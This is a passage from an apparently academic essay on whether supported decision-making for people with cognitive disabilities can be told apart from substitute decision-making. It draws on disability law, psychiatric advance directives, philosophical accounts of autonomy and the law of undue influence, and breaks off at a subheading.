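Public justification requires deliberation to start from the patient's perspective, which must be able to rule out a course that would otherwise be advisable. It is not enough for the decision to fit her perspective, or for her perspective to break a tie between options that other people have already approved. The supporter has to give the justification aloud to people such as the doctor, a patient advocate or a social worker. They should form their own view of what the patient cares about, and challenge the supporter if the justification does not match it.

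Under these rules, John could tell Jane over breakfast that he would turn the drug down, but at the clinic he would have to explain, in front of her, why refusing suited her. He might say that she hates hospitals and would rather spend her mornings walking. The doctor might answer that Jane had said at the last visit that she would try almost anything, and ask her about it. In Peterson and colleagues' version of the story, nobody at the clinic gives a reason.

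### Whether this is substituted judgment under another name

McCarthy and Howard raise the objection that their own account turns support into substitution. The supporter they describe puts the patient's perspective into words and also does some independent thinking, which sounds like a substitute who chooses what the patient would have chosen. They give three answers.

The two roles differ first in the evidence they require. A substitute can simply imagine what the patient would want if she were fully informed and able to reason about the decision. For Kristina Chew's son Charlie, that would mean imagining someone with a different mind, and there is no reason to expect that person to want what Charlie wants. A supporter has to draw out the patient's actual view before the decision can go ahead.

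They also answer that a substitute and a supporter have different rights to interpret the patient. Others assume that a substitute knows the patient's mind, so he does not have to defend his interpretation of it, whereas a supporter must defend his to both the patient and the medical team.

A substitute decides alone, even if he asks for advice, and outsiders may object only if he exceeds his powers or seems unfit for the role. Supported decision-making is collaborative, so objections are a normal part of it.

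The answer about evidence distinguishes the supporter from the textbook substitute, but not from a good modern guardian. Barclay cites Australian legislation that requires guardians to find out a person's wishes, much as substitutes must in England, and this duty does not stop them from being guardians.

McCarthy and Howard weaken their own answer about interpretation. They say that if a third party and the supporter cannot resolve a disagreement, the third party has some obligation to defer to the supporter's reading, though other considerations can outweigh it. So John has to explain himself to the doctor, but he will often prevail even if she remains unconvinced.

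Collaboration shows that the supporter lacks sole authority over the decision, but it does not give that authority to the patient. McCarthy and Howard even describe the patient as affirming that the supporter is "an appropriate decision-maker", a role that should be the patient's own.

They could have given a better reply by citing their own fifth condition, under which a supporter has to leave when the person refuses him, whatever anyone thinks of her reasons. A guardian normally keeps his position when the ward objects. Elicitation, justification and discussion can all improve how a substitute decides, but the person's power to dismiss him takes away his control over the decision, at least if she can use it.

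McCarthy and Howard concede one inequality. On their account, a patient with full use of her cognitive abilities may exclude everyone else and decide alone, while patients with intellectual disabilities are guaranteed only that their own perspectives will predominate. They would remove the inequality by questioning the ideal of independence for everyone. Some choices, such as a plan for labour or a preventive mastectomy, may express a woman's deepest values, but more often people make medical decisions to get well or stop hurting, and are glad of other people's views.

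That is probably true of most patients, but it does not resolve the worry. A woman who follows her husband's advice can stop listening to him, even if she never does. McCarthy and Howard hold that a supporter's power matters even when he does not use it, so a patient's unused power to exclude him should matter too. They could easily add this power to their account, for instance through the explicit agreement that Peterson and colleagues recommend.

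### When silence counts as endorsement

Wasserman and McMahan treat endorsing as something a person does, unlike McCarthy and Howard, who treat it largely as not objecting and acknowledge that their conditions may seem modest. Their third condition brings back the interpretation problem, because someone has to judge whether a frown or a turned head is an objection.

It comes back in an easier form, because the condition depends on whether the person is resisting rather than on what the person thinks. Several people can check for resistance, as they can when Jane pulls her arm away.

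But the wording doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. If any sign that might be an objection blocks a decision, then Jane's tears at the sight of a needle could block an infusion she had requested the day before. If the sign counts only when an observer is satisfied that she is rejecting the treatment and not just the needle, the observer regains much of the discretion that the condition was meant to remove. McCarthy and Howard want third parties to side with a patient who appears to object unless there is good reason not to. Their view is closer to the first, stricter reading, which seems safer because delaying an infusion harms Jane less than forcing one on her.

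A harder problem is that silence is evidence of agreement only if the person would have noticed the decision and protested. Steve can push a feeding tube away, but he has no similar way to object if one is never inserted. A decision not to insert one would therefore meet the third condition, however much he would have wanted to live. For Steve, the condition protects against unwanted treatment much better than it protects against neglect.

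The same is true of Jess, who did not object when her favourite son locked her in the laundry. The other conditions have to protect her. Someone would need to give her a real opportunity to complain, and her son would have to explain to outsiders how locking her in and giving her too little food followed from what she cared about.

McCarthy and Howard say that their account applies mainly to patients whose activity gives a clear indication of an evaluative perspective. That excludes a permanently unresponsive patient, who could never contest anything. It does not settle the case of someone like Steve, who makes his perspective on food plain but not how he sees a longer life without it. His supporters could look for a positive sign, for instance by letting him handle the equipment on different days and watching his reactions. But even if he accepted the tube when handling it, that would not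 show that he accepts life without food. If he gives no sign about that, his lack of protest does not make the decision his, and whoever makes it should acknowledge it as their own.

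## Whether accountability, revocability and endorsement separate the two

Before a helper can acknowledge a decision as his own, he has to recognise that he made it. Defenders of supported decision-making point to three signs that the person is still the one deciding. The helper has to answer for what he did, the person can get rid of him, and the person accepts the result. Each sign can serve as a test:

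- **Accountability:** an arrangement is support if the helper must justify what he did to someone who can correct or punish him.
- **Revocability:** an arrangement is support if the person can reject the decision or dismiss the helper.
- **Endorsement:** an arrangement is support if the person accepts the decision as their own.

Consider how each test, used alone, handles five cases.

A court appoints a woman guardian of her brother's property. She sends the court yearly accounts, and he cannot dismiss her. She sells his house over his objection, and a year later he says she was right.

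An elderly woman gives her nephew a power of attorney, which she can cancel whenever she likes. He buys and sells her investments without asking her. She reads his quarterly statements and approves, and she could sue him if he misused her money.

A man explains a tenancy agreement to his neighbour, who then decides whether to sign it. Nobody supervises him.

A licensed financial adviser makes recommendations to a client, who has accepted every one of them for ten years.

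A woman with bipolar disorder signs a directive while she is well, instructing her hospital to treat her during a manic episode even if she refuses. She later becomes manic and refuses treatment, and the hospital treats her. A tribunal can review the hospital's actions.

| Case | Who decides | Accountability test | Revocability test | Endorsement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-supervised guardian | The guardian | Support | Substitution | Support, once the brother approves |
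| Agent with a revocable power | The nephew | Support | Support | Support |
| Friend who explains | The neighbour | Substitution | Support | Support |
| Adviser whose client always agrees | Unclear | Support | Support | Support |
| Patient bound by a directive | Disputed | Support | Substitution | Support by her earlier view, substitution by her present one |

### Accountability

The accountability test misclassifies both the guardian and the friend. It counts the guardian as a supporter because a court can remove her, and the friend as a substitute because no one will ever review his account of the tenancy agreement. The test picks out arrangements in which somebody can catch a mistake, and people need that protection from substitutes at least as much as from supporters.

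Accountability can even be an argument for substitution. Scholten and Gather (2018) object to the UN Committee's view that everyone keeps legal capacity at all times in *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention*. On that view, if John works out for himself that Jane does not want the drug and tells the doctor so, the law treats the refusal as Jane's own act. Because John has not officially made a decision, nobody can ask whether Jane endorses his decision.

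Jane also bears the consequences. Scholten and Gather point out that a patient who signs a consent form gives up the right to sue over harms the doctor properly warned her about, unless the medical team was negligent. If John had in effect consented for her, she would lose that right and he would not be held responsible. They propose that the doctor assess whether Jane can understand and appreciate the choice with John's help. If she can, she decides, and she can approve or challenge what he did. Otherwise, a named substitute decides and takes responsibility.

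They reject dividing responsibility between Jane and John according to how much each contributed. They argue that legal capacity would have to be divided too, and that it is often very hard to say how much of a joint decision belongs to each person.

But John can answer for his own conduct without sharing in the decision. A solicitor who misdescribes a contract may be liable for the bad advice, although only the client signed. The law could likewise hold John liable for concealing the option of waiting six months, though discovering that he concealed it is more difficult. Scholten and Gather fairly complain that the Committee wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter but doesn't explain how. McCarthy and Howard's five conditions partly answer this by requiring the supporter to give his reasons aloud, in front of people who may disagree.

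### Revocability

The revocability test classifies the guardian and the friend correctly but not the nephew, who decides alone what to buy and sell. His aunt can dismiss him, but if he sells her shares in January and she learns of it in April, dismissing him will not reverse the sale. He may also fall outside the UN Committee's definition of a substitute. His aunt chose him and lost no legal capacity, so he would meet the definition only if he based his decisions on his own idea of her best interests.

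A stricter version of the test would require that the person can reject each decision before it takes effect. The nephew would then have to propose every sale and wait for an answer. This would give his aunt much more control, though only over what he proposes. If he never suggests moving her savings out of a failing company, she has nothing to reject. Jane is in the same position if John does not tell her that she could wait.

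A person may also have a right to dismiss a supporter but depend on that supporter too much to use it. A woman whose supporter also cooks her meals and drives her to the clinic may put up with a lot of bad support before dismissing him.

The test gives an answer in the financial adviser's case, but not a very informative one. The client could have left at any time in ten years. She may have stayed because she checked his recommendations and liked them, or because she stopped reading them in the second year.

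### Endorsement after the event

The guardian's brother came to approve of the sale of his house, and many people who have been through much worse also come to approve of what was done to them. Burch, in *Autonomy, Respect, and the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in Crisis*, cites a study of psychiatric patients in 11 countries who had been admitted to hospital against their will. After one month 55% thought the admission had been right, and after three months 63% did. In countries with stronger safeguards for patients' autonomy, the figures were 71% and 86%. Scholten and Gather cite another study, in which doctors had overridden the treatment preferences of incompetent patients, and 83% of the patients approved afterwards.

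These figures are relevant to whether compulsory treatment is justified, but they do not make the admission the patient's decision, since somebody else made it while the patient was refusing. A patient who later approves is judging somebody else's decision, much as a voter may approve of a law she had no part in passing.

So the endorsement test has to require that the person accept the decision when it is made. But a supporter who can shape someone's choices can also shape what she accepts. If John has spent the week frightening Jane about bleeding, she will sincerely endorse the refusal.

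### Where an endorsement comes from

Philosophers faced this problem when they tried to say what makes a desire a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential answer was that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants heroin but wishes the craving did not move him, while a willing addict is content to be moved by it. By Frankfurt's standard, the craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it does not belong to the unwilling one.

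Burch repeats a question from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who asked what would follow if the drug itself caused the willing addict to approve of his craving. A supporter could similarly produce both a person's choice and their satisfaction with it, and the two would match perfectly.

If we test a person's endorsement by asking whether she also endorses that endorsement, the supporter could have shaped the second attitude too, so it would need checking in turn, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists this regress objection among the most prominent objections to theories like Frankfurt's. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment ends the series, and later that it ends when the person is satisfied, meaning that she feels no "restlessness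 or resistance" about what moves her. That stops the regress, but someone whom a supporter has thoroughly won over also feels no restlessness, so the reply has the same weakness as treating silence as agreement.

Gerald Dworkin added a requirement of procedural independence, under which a person's reflection on her desires must not be the product of manipulation. He placed no limit on what she may then choose, and allowed that an autonomous person might choose to live at someone else's command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that acting on one's own judgement can include judging that one should do what somebody else advises. The financial adviser's client, for example, may have decided for herself, on good evidence, that he knows more about pensions than she does. Under Dworkin's requirement, whether she follows his advice autonomously then depends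 on how she came to trust him.

John Christman made the history of a desire central. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his three conditions, which in simpler words are:

1. The person did not resist the way the desire developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
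3. Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

These conditions exclude cases that simple endorsement would accept. Suppose the adviser earns a hidden commission on everything he recommends. His client is happy with her pension but would be furious to learn how he chose it, so her agreement fails the first condition. A nurse could partly test the condition in Jane's case by telling her that waiting was also possible and that the bleeds are usually tiny, then seeing whether she still wanted to refuse and how she felt about not having heard this from John.

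The regress comes back in the second condition. A woman who has learned over forty years that her husband knows best may hear exactly how he steered her and see nothing wrong with it. Her reaction counts for little if he also taught her to react that way. To rule out such cases, Christman needs an account of which influences inhibit self-reflection. But a general account of which influences leave a person's thinking her own would already be most of an answer to the collapse argument.

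The conditions are also hard to apply to the people who need the most support. Kristina Chew's son Charlie may never have considered how he came to want something. Someone would have to guess whether he would have objected if he had, and interpretation was already a problem because it relies on such guesses. Mele notes that the third condition, as Christman wrote it, covers only reflection on how the desire arose. Christman told Mele that he also wanted the person to be minimally rational now. Adding that requirement would bring back something close to the functional test of mental capacity, which the UN Committee rejects.

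### When a person endorses a plan and then revokes it

In psychiatry, people sometimes endorse a decision in advance and resist it when the time comes. A psychiatric advance directive records how someone wants to be treated in a future crisis. In *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019) describe two patients they invented based on their clinical experience.

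Daniel, who is 23, has schizophrenia. After a hospital stay, he wrote that if he became psychotic again he did not want drugs such as haloperidol, because of their side effects, and that he did best on a low dose of olanzapine or quetiapine. He is now psychotic and has been hitting his head against a wall. He refuses all medication because he believes the psychiatrist wants to poison him.

Debby, who has bipolar disorder, drew up a crisis plan with a psychiatrist and a social worker. In it, she named her former husband, Jason, as someone she does not want to see during a manic episode. During one, she says that Jason is coming that evening and that she will leave the hospital if the staff keep him out.

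If revocability is the test, Debby has just cancelled her plan and Jason may come in. If the test is her considered endorsement, the staff should follow the plan. The UN Committee's position implies that Debby has cancelled it, because the Committee holds that people keep their legal capacity even in a crisis. Advance directives would then take effect only when patients could not communicate. Scholten and colleagues object that this would make directives useless in the situations people write them for, when patients will express strong wishes that they reject when well.

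They would first offer Daniel and Debby more support, such as time to calm down, a peer worker or a trusted friend. If either still could not understand the choice, a substitute would decide, guided mainly by the directive. They do not recommend enforcing the directive regardless of the consequences. They are inclined to think that forcing medication on Daniel would not be justified while gentler methods remain. They would try to persuade Debby and Jason to postpone the visit, and if that failed, they might let Jason come with a staff member present.

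Some people want to give up the power to revoke. In a self-binding directive, a person agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person cannot withdraw this agreement in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

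In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey sent to a British charity's mailing list. Of 565 people with bipolar disorder who explained their view of self-binding directives, 463 (82%) supported them, of whom 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter, who consents in advance to being detained by mental health staff, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." The result probably overstates support. Only about 6% of the people on the list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think such a directive is a good idea. Undecided respondents were also much less likely to explain their view.

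Of the 65 who rejected the directives, 26 thought their judgement when unwell could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done while manic, and expected a psychiatrist to press for an agreement to hospital treatment anyway. Another had a controlling family and was afraid of being committed to a plan forever. For these two, the directive might be the product of someone else's influence, and it would then bind them to a decision that was never properly theirs, at a time when they could no longer get out of it.

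The Committee suggests that people specify in a directive when it takes effect, so that nobody has to test their capacity. Scholten and colleagues reply that research suggests users prefer self-binding directives that depend on a loss of capacity. They also doubt that the Committee can explain why a clear refusal does not revoke the directive. This second objection is hard to answer, because if Debby has full legal capacity while she is manic, she would seem to have the power to revoke her directive.

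The Canadian writers Bach and Kerzner offer a compromise for when someone's decision-making abilities fall below a threshold. People who know her well may then act on the intentions that fit her identity over time, and the law treats their actions as an exercise of her own legal capacity. Scholten and colleagues observe that this seems to permit the same things a substitute could do under their own model. Burch says more bluntly that if supporters override what someone says because it does not match their reading of who she is, they have made "substitute decisions masquerading as support".

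Burch is right about the name. Debby wrote the plan, so in one sense she decided that Jason should stay away. But if the staff turn him back at the door while she shouts for him to come in, they are overruling her. The fact that she wrote the plan may well justify this, but it does not give her authority over what happens that evening.

### Using the tests together

An obvious repair is to count someone as supporting a decision only if they pass all three tests. That would exclude the guardian, because her brother cannot dismiss her, but it would also exclude the friend who explains the tenancy agreement, because he is accountable to nobody. It would include the nephew, who decides what happens to his aunt's money, because he is accountable to her, she can cancel his power, and she approves of what he does.

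The nephew passes all three tests because none of them depends on how he reaches a decision. Accountability and revocability concern what can happen to him afterwards, and endorsement concerns how his aunt feels about the result. All three are good safeguards, but people need safeguards no matter who decides.

A fourth test, suggested here, concerns what the outcome depends on. A decision counts as supported if the outcome would have changed had the person's wishes been different, but would have stayed the same had an equally able supporter with other views taken over. If the outcome is *f*(*w*, *v*), where *w* is the person's wishes and *v* the supporter's views, then in support *f* should vary with *w*, but not with *v* when *w* is fixed.

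Asking about the person's wishes comes close to Groll's idea of a structurally decisive will, which Barclay uses to define support. As an earlier example showed, that idea doesn't detect John's influence if he leads Jane to the answer he wants but would have obeyed any answer she gave. Asking what would have happened with a different supporter can reveal that influence. If Jane's sister, who knows her equally well and thinks the drug is worth trying, had spent the week with her instead, Jane might have said yes.

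Imagining a different supporter also tests claims about what a person who cannot speak wants. Barclay imagines a Jehovah's Witness who says that her daughter, who has a profound cognitive disability, does not want a blood transfusion. An equally devoted mother of another faith, who had seen the same gestures and heard the same sounds, would almost certainly not report this refusal, because it came from the first mother's religion. But both mothers would probably agree if the claim were that the daughter dislikes a certain care worker.

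The nephew now counts as the one deciding, because he sold his aunt's oil shares on his own view that oil has no future, and another competent agent would have kept them. If she had told him to sell once the price reached a certain level, any agent would have sold, and he would only have been carrying out her decision. The friend clearly counts as supporting the decision, provided he explains the agreement fairly. If the financial adviser's client would have accepted the opposite advice just as readily from an equally qualified rival, the adviser has been making her decisions.

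This test may seem too harsh on people who choose an adviser for his views. A Catholic who takes a moral question to her priest would get different advice from a rabbi, but the priest has not taken the decision away from her. She knew roughly where he stood and wanted guidance from that position. The test should therefore vary only the views that the person has not knowingly chosen to rely on. Jane may have chosen John for his caution, but she did not choose to have him leave out an option.

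Other difficulties are less easy to remove:

- A faithful guardian can pass. If she does whatever her brother wants, as any other faithful guardian would, his wishes determine the outcome, but he still lacks the legal authority to decide. So the fourth test cannot replace the question of who has authority.
- It does not say which wishes count. Daniel's directive is specific enough that most doctors would read it in the same way, so their own views would have little effect. But the test cannot tell them whether to follow what he wrote or what he is shouting.
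- People with no settled wish will be swayed by almost any supporter. Some influence of this kind is normal, and the test can only show how large it is.
- "Equally able" includes knowing the person well. Where only one relative can understand someone's signals, there may be nobody to compare her with.

Nobody can rerun Jane's week with a different supporter, but a doctor can ask Jane's sister separately what Jane wants, or have a second person explain the choice to Jane on another day. If the answers differ, the doctor has a reason to look more closely before accepting Jane's nod. Matching answers are only weak evidence, because the two supporters may share a view that Jane does not. The survey respondent who valued mania complained that psychiatrists all see it as destructive, and a second psychiatrist would not be a check on that view.

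### Whether it is better to substitute openly

Barclay argues that when a helper finds that the decision depends on his own views, openly deciding for the person can show more respect than continuing to call it support. Her argument is based on what conduct expresses, which may differ from what people intend. Drawing on the philosophers Anderson and Pildes, she gives the example of men complimenting women at work on their looks at a time when few people saw this as insulting. The compliments were still insulting because of how they fitted with the way workplaces treated women.

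Barclay applies this to Rose, whose carers accepted her refusal of cancer treatment. People with cognitive disabilities have long been medically neglected as well as denied choices. Given this history, she argues, disregarding Rose's wellbeing plausibly expresses the attitude that her life matters less, even if her carers felt only respect for her right to choose.

Barclay borrows a comparison from Viki Pedersen. Joe tells Ben, as a prank, that he is about to drink poison. Ben makes sure that Joe understands and means it, then stands by while he drinks. Joe is entitled to feel let down. But Barclay finds standing by more troubling in Rose's case, because Joe understood what he said he was doing and Rose did not.

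Barclay does not conclude that doctors should have forced chemotherapy on Rose. But a surrogate who let her refuse would have weighed her life against her terror and admitted that either choice meant a serious loss, which carers can avoid doing if they say only that Rose has decided.

Burch's account of respect is a strong reply, although he too defends substitution and dislikes support in name only. He uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term "recognition respect" for giving proper weight to someone's dignity as a person. Patients who come to agree with compulsory treatment usually do not feel that it denied them this respect. But some people believe they are able to decide and never come to agree. Burch argues that they will experience being overruled as an insult to their equal standing, even if they did need help, and that this insult can harm them more than the danger itself.

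Suppose a surrogate had told Rose, "I have decided that you need not have the treatment, because it would frighten you too much." Rose would have got what she wanted, but she might still have answered, as Bob could answer his surgeon, that the decision was never the surrogate's to make. The surrogate's honesty about deciding for her would not have made it less insulting.

Barclay's view of how actions get their meaning also helps the reply. She accepts that denying a stigmatised group its own decisions sends a troubling message. If past neglect affects the message the carers send by holding back, past guardianship must also affect the message a surrogate sends by taking over.

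Her argument is therefore much more convincing for Steve than for Rose. Steve had given no sign of how he weighed eating against a longer life, so a surrogate who admits to deciding about the feeding tube would not be overriding any decision of his. Rose had made a decision and stated it aloud many times. A surrogate would have needed to show that she misunderstood her illness badly enough to justify taking the decision from her, and Rose would probably never have accepted that.

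## How law draws the line

If somebody had asked a judge to overrule Rose, the judge would have had to rule her refusal either valid or invalid, because the hospital needed to know which it was. This would be true even if support and substitution lie on a continuum.

According to the collapse argument, no observer can say where helping someone decide stops and deciding for them begins. Courts answer questions like this all the time, and if judges can apply a line, give reasons and correct one another on appeal, the argument is too strong. But people can reliably apply a line that is in the wrong place. The old status test, based on diagnosis, was very easy to apply, but it disqualified many people who could have decided for themselves.

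### Whether best interpretation is support

The dispute over the UN Committee's "best interpretation" standard concerns people like Steve, when nobody knows whether he would want a feeding tube. Suppose his sister watches how he eats, talks to his care workers and concludes that he would refuse the tube. The Committee would treat this as Steve's own decision, made with support, while critics think his sister has made it for him.

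Jill Stavert largely sides with the Committee in *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*. She argues that a state must first give people with disabilities enough support to put them in the same position as everyone else. Only then may it restrict anyone's rights, and it must use the same criteria for all. For example, if a man in a psychiatric crisis endangers others, the ordinary civil and criminal law applies to him, and staff may also give him a safe space while they find out what he really wants.

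This responds well to the fear that the Committee would abandon patients in a crisis, but it helps less with Steve's case. He endangers nobody, and his wishes about the tube remain unknown however long his sister waits.

Stavert also describes how changing a law's wording can achieve little. Scotland left the phrase "best interests" out of its mental health and incapacity statutes because it sounded paternalistic. Both statutes require decision-makers to take account of the person's past and present wishes, but give those wishes no more weight than the statutes' other principles. A Scottish guardian can therefore consider a person's wishes carefully and still decide against them.

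Scholten and Gather want to keep a test of decision-making ability, partly because it can protect people from their helpers. If a son insists on speaking for his mother, a doctor who has found her competent can tell him that she decides for herself. They complain that the Committee, which rejects such tests, offers no other way of telling who needs support. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* adds that support will sometimes be inadequate, whereas the Committee seems to assume that people who receive support will then decide autonomously.

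Scholten and Gather accept the Committee's reading of Article 12, although they could have argued that the treaty permits their own model, because they did not want to turn a real disagreement into a dispute about words. In *The Universal Right to Legal Capacity*, Opgenhaffen (2022) replies in effect that much of the disagreement is about words. Traditionally, a decision is substituted if somebody else makes it, even if it is what the person would have wanted. Opgenhaffen takes the Committee to mean only decisions that go against what the person would have wanted. On this reading, if Steve's sister correctly interprets what he would want, she is his spokeswoman, and he keeps his legal capacity although he has said nothing.

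Opgenhaffen, however, quotes the Committee's definition in its 2014 wording. A later correction made even a faithful guardian count as a substitute decision-maker. The reading still fits a supporter whom the person chose, but it no longer fits a faithful guardian, the case on which the two sides disagree most.

Opgenhaffen's account also reconciles the sides only by weakening the distinction between support and substitution. If any decision that matches what the person would have wanted counts as support, then so does substituted judgment, a standard that families and doctors have used for decades and that has long been called substitution. A critic who says that best interpretation is substitution under another name could accept the whole account and take it as confirmation.

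His more useful contribution is to separate three questions that the debate runs together:

- What makes a person's will reliable?
- What is good support?
- When may others depart from a reliable will?

Suppose a woman with dementia refuses a vaccine because she is afraid of needles, but her life story shows that she wanted to stay healthy and never minded vaccinations before. Opgenhaffen thinks that someone who knows that story should point out the conflict and help her resolve it. The first question is whether her refusal is reliable. If she still refuses, the second is whether anyone may depart from her will and vaccinate her, which he thinks it makes sense to ask only after the first is settled. If the state does not force vaccines on other people who are afraid of needles, it may not force one on her.

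Opgenhaffen concedes that outsiders will have to judge whether what someone says reflects a reliable will, and that any method of judging will affect people with disabilities more than others. He calls the hope for a method that doesn't "naïve, utopianist and even dangerous". He offers no method of his own, and doesn't say who should compare the person's refusal with her life story or how to keep their own idea of what is good for her out of the comparison.

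Skowron objects to treating interpretation as a matter of accuracy, because interpreting people changes them. Suppose a support worker takes a woman swimming to find out whether she likes it. If she loves it, the worker has helped to create the preference in the report. Another worker might sigh whenever the woman speaks, until she stops asking for things, and then accurately report that she has no particular wishes. Both workers would meet a standard that required only a true report. Skowron therefore argues that "best" must describe the process of interpretation, and that the rights in the rest of the convention should govern that process.

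On this view, the collapse argument's third premise is right that supporters supply part of the content of unclear wishes, but that isn't always bad. The view also gives courts something to examine, because a judge who can't directly check whether Steve's sister read him correctly can still ask whom she consulted, what she let him try and how he reacted.

### The Australian proposal to drop the division

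Christine Bigby and her colleagues, whose spectrum view came up earlier, developed their proposal in a 2023 report for Australia's Disability Royal Commission. They consulted 77 people, including people with cognitive disabilities, relatives, advocates and service providers, according to the Commission's summary, *Diversity, dignity, equity and best practice*.

Bigby explains the proposal for the general public in Compass' *Unravelling supported decision-making*, on a website about elder abuse. Most people, she writes, take a "binary approach", in which support adds to a person's abilities until they reach the threshold for deciding. If they still fall short, somebody else decides in their best interests. People with profound intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia are unlikely to reach the threshold with any amount of help, so under this approach they get only substitution.

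Under Bigby's "principled approach", the person's preferences are at the centre of every decision, whoever makes it. A supporter might explain the options, or let the person experience them and then interpret how the person reacts. The approach also applies to guardians, and Bigby (2024) quotes an advocate and carer who wanted support to continue "even when there is a guardian".

The proposal would probably help Steve. The principled approach gives people a reason to keep studying what he likes, every day and about small things as well as large ones. Under the binary approach, nobody has that reason once an official has classified him as needing a substitute.

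But it still needs a line. Compass describes one exception. If a person's preferences would put them at serious risk of lasting physical or financial harm, a substitute decides, guided by both those preferences and the person's wellbeing. In the Disability Royal Commission's summary, an authorised person may decide only for someone who cannot understand the risk even with support. That condition reintroduces a test of mental capacity for dangerous decisions. The test would apply to Rose's refusal of cancer treatment, and somebody would have to judge whether she understood that she was dying.

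The summary also includes people who don't fit its own definition. It describes the person with a disability as remaining in control of the decision, but includes people whose supporters have to work out what they want. Steve does not control a decision that his sister reaches by interpreting him, however conscientious she is. A post on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy calls the report essential reading but criticizes the "bizarre linguistic tangles" that arise when people call a decision supported although someone else has constructed it. The post favors the treaty's phrase, support for the exercise of legal capacity, which also covers carrying out decisions.

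According to Compass, defenders of the binary approach worry, more practically, that pretending a substitute is a supporter could lead to abuse. A tribunal would at least look at Steve's sister before making her his guardian.

Australian law has adopted the principle of supported decision-making but still distinguishes support from substitution. Tasmania, Queensland and Victoria still appoint guardians, but require them to reflect the person's preferences except where autonomy and safety clash. The Australian Government's *Disability Royal Commission Progress Report 2025* (2025) records that five states and territories accepted in principle the Royal Commission's principles for supported decision-making. It also records that all Australian governments regard substitution as a last resort, which assumes that they can tell it apart from support.

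### Answering yes or no without a measure

The Committee objects that nobody can see inside another person's mind. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2023) reply in *Mental capacity* that functional tests of capacity are not meant to do that. A memory test score cannot show that a particular person is unable to make a particular decision. Under English law, the assessor is expected to give reasons for the conclusion, which others can then challenge.

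They compare this with working out the age of young asylum seekers. Some have no birth certificate and do not know when they were born, and no medical examination can settle whether they are over 18. Officials must still classify each of them as a child or an adult, because the law treats the two differently. English courts have developed a procedure for age-assessment interviews, which the Court of Appeal called a "sophisticated and disciplined form of subjective assessment".

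Sometimes a government can avoid drawing the line. Britain used to give certain help to people whom doctors expected to die within six months. Doctors found this so hard to predict, and the results were so unjust, that the government abandoned the rule. But a hospital probably can't avoid deciding about Jane, because it must either give her the drug or not, and it needs to know whose decision to follow.

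The line can also move while the person stays the same. In *A Local Authority v JB*, English courts had to decide whether a man could make decisions about having sex. The evidence was that he could not understand that a partner must consent, or use that fact in deciding. The first judge thought he did not need to, because a partner's consent was not part of the information relevant to his decision. The Court of Appeal and then the Supreme Court thought it was. The line moved because the judges disagreed about what a person deciding to have sex ought to consider.

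Ruck Keene and colleagues regard this openness as a strength because the public can see the value judgement and argue with it. They are right that an open judgement is better than a hidden one. But the case also supports the Committee's complaint that capacity depends on social and political choices, as Ruck Keene and colleagues admit when they call capacity partly a social construct. They argue that the state needs the concept to decide when to protect people, when to leave them alone and when to hold them to their promises, and the Committee has not said what the state would use instead.

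They add that if the law abolished the concept and simply followed people's will and preferences, reasonable observers would disagree instead about what those were. It would be just as hard to reconcile Jane's long habit of accepting treatment with her present tears at the sight of a needle. The Australian proposal supports their point, because it brought back a capacity test for high-stakes decisions.

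Ruck Keene and colleagues think the Committee may have changed its mind, because it recommended that Australia adopt a framework from a 2014 Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) report. That framework accepts a functional test provided that the emphasis is on support. This is weak evidence of a general change, since the Committee was still pressing Canada and Finland to replace substituted decision-making in 2025. When nobody can determine a person's wishes, the ALRC's rule is that the relevant human rights should guide the decision. For Steve, a right to life seems to favour the tube and a right to bodily integrity seems to count against it, so someone other than Steve would have to rank them.

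### When influence makes a decision someone else's

The disputes so far concern people who cannot say what they want. The law of undue influence deals with people who say it clearly but may be repeating somebody else. Under it, an English court can set aside a contract, gift or will that one person obtained through such influence over another. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, identifies six versions of this idea and asks which would suit supporters.

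| Model | Influence is undue when | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Modes of influence | The supporter uses fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation | UN Committee |
| Will-based | The decision does not express the person's free will | *Hall v Hall*, *Re T* |
| Inference-based | One person has influence over the other, and the transaction is hard to explain otherwise | *Etridge* |
| Will-based mental incapacity | Pressure leaves the person unable to weigh the relevant information | *Re A* |
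| Will and vulnerability | Somebody overbears the will of a vulnerable adult | *Re L*, *Meyers* |
| Discursive control | The supporter restricts the person's response to the options, or open discussion of them | Craigie's own proposal |

Courts developed most of these ideas to deal with people who take advantage of others. Craigie expects supporters will more often be well-meaning people who push too hard for a sensible choice.

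In an invented example, Tom, who has a mild learning disability, wants to spend all of his £2,000 savings on following a band around Europe. His sister Anna, who helps him make decisions about money, thinks he should keep it in case his boiler breaks. She brings this up kindly and truthfully every evening, and after two weeks Tom puts the money into a savings account. Anna gains nothing, and Tom is probably better off, though he wanted to see the band.

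#### Threats and tricks

Anna has not frightened, threatened or deceived Tom, so she has done nothing wrong by the Committee's list of warning signs. Craigie discusses a case from the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland that looks like manipulation for money, and the list works better there. A young woman with a mild learning disability makes friends with a group of tattoo enthusiasts. They tell her that she can stay in the group only if she gets several large tattoos from an artist they know, and the cost will leave her struggling to pay her bills.

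Even here, the suggested remedy is only for supporters to check that she knows all the options and their drawbacks, and to give her time and a suitable place to think. But she may fully understand the drawbacks of the tattoos and still be afraid of losing her friends.

#### Led but not driven

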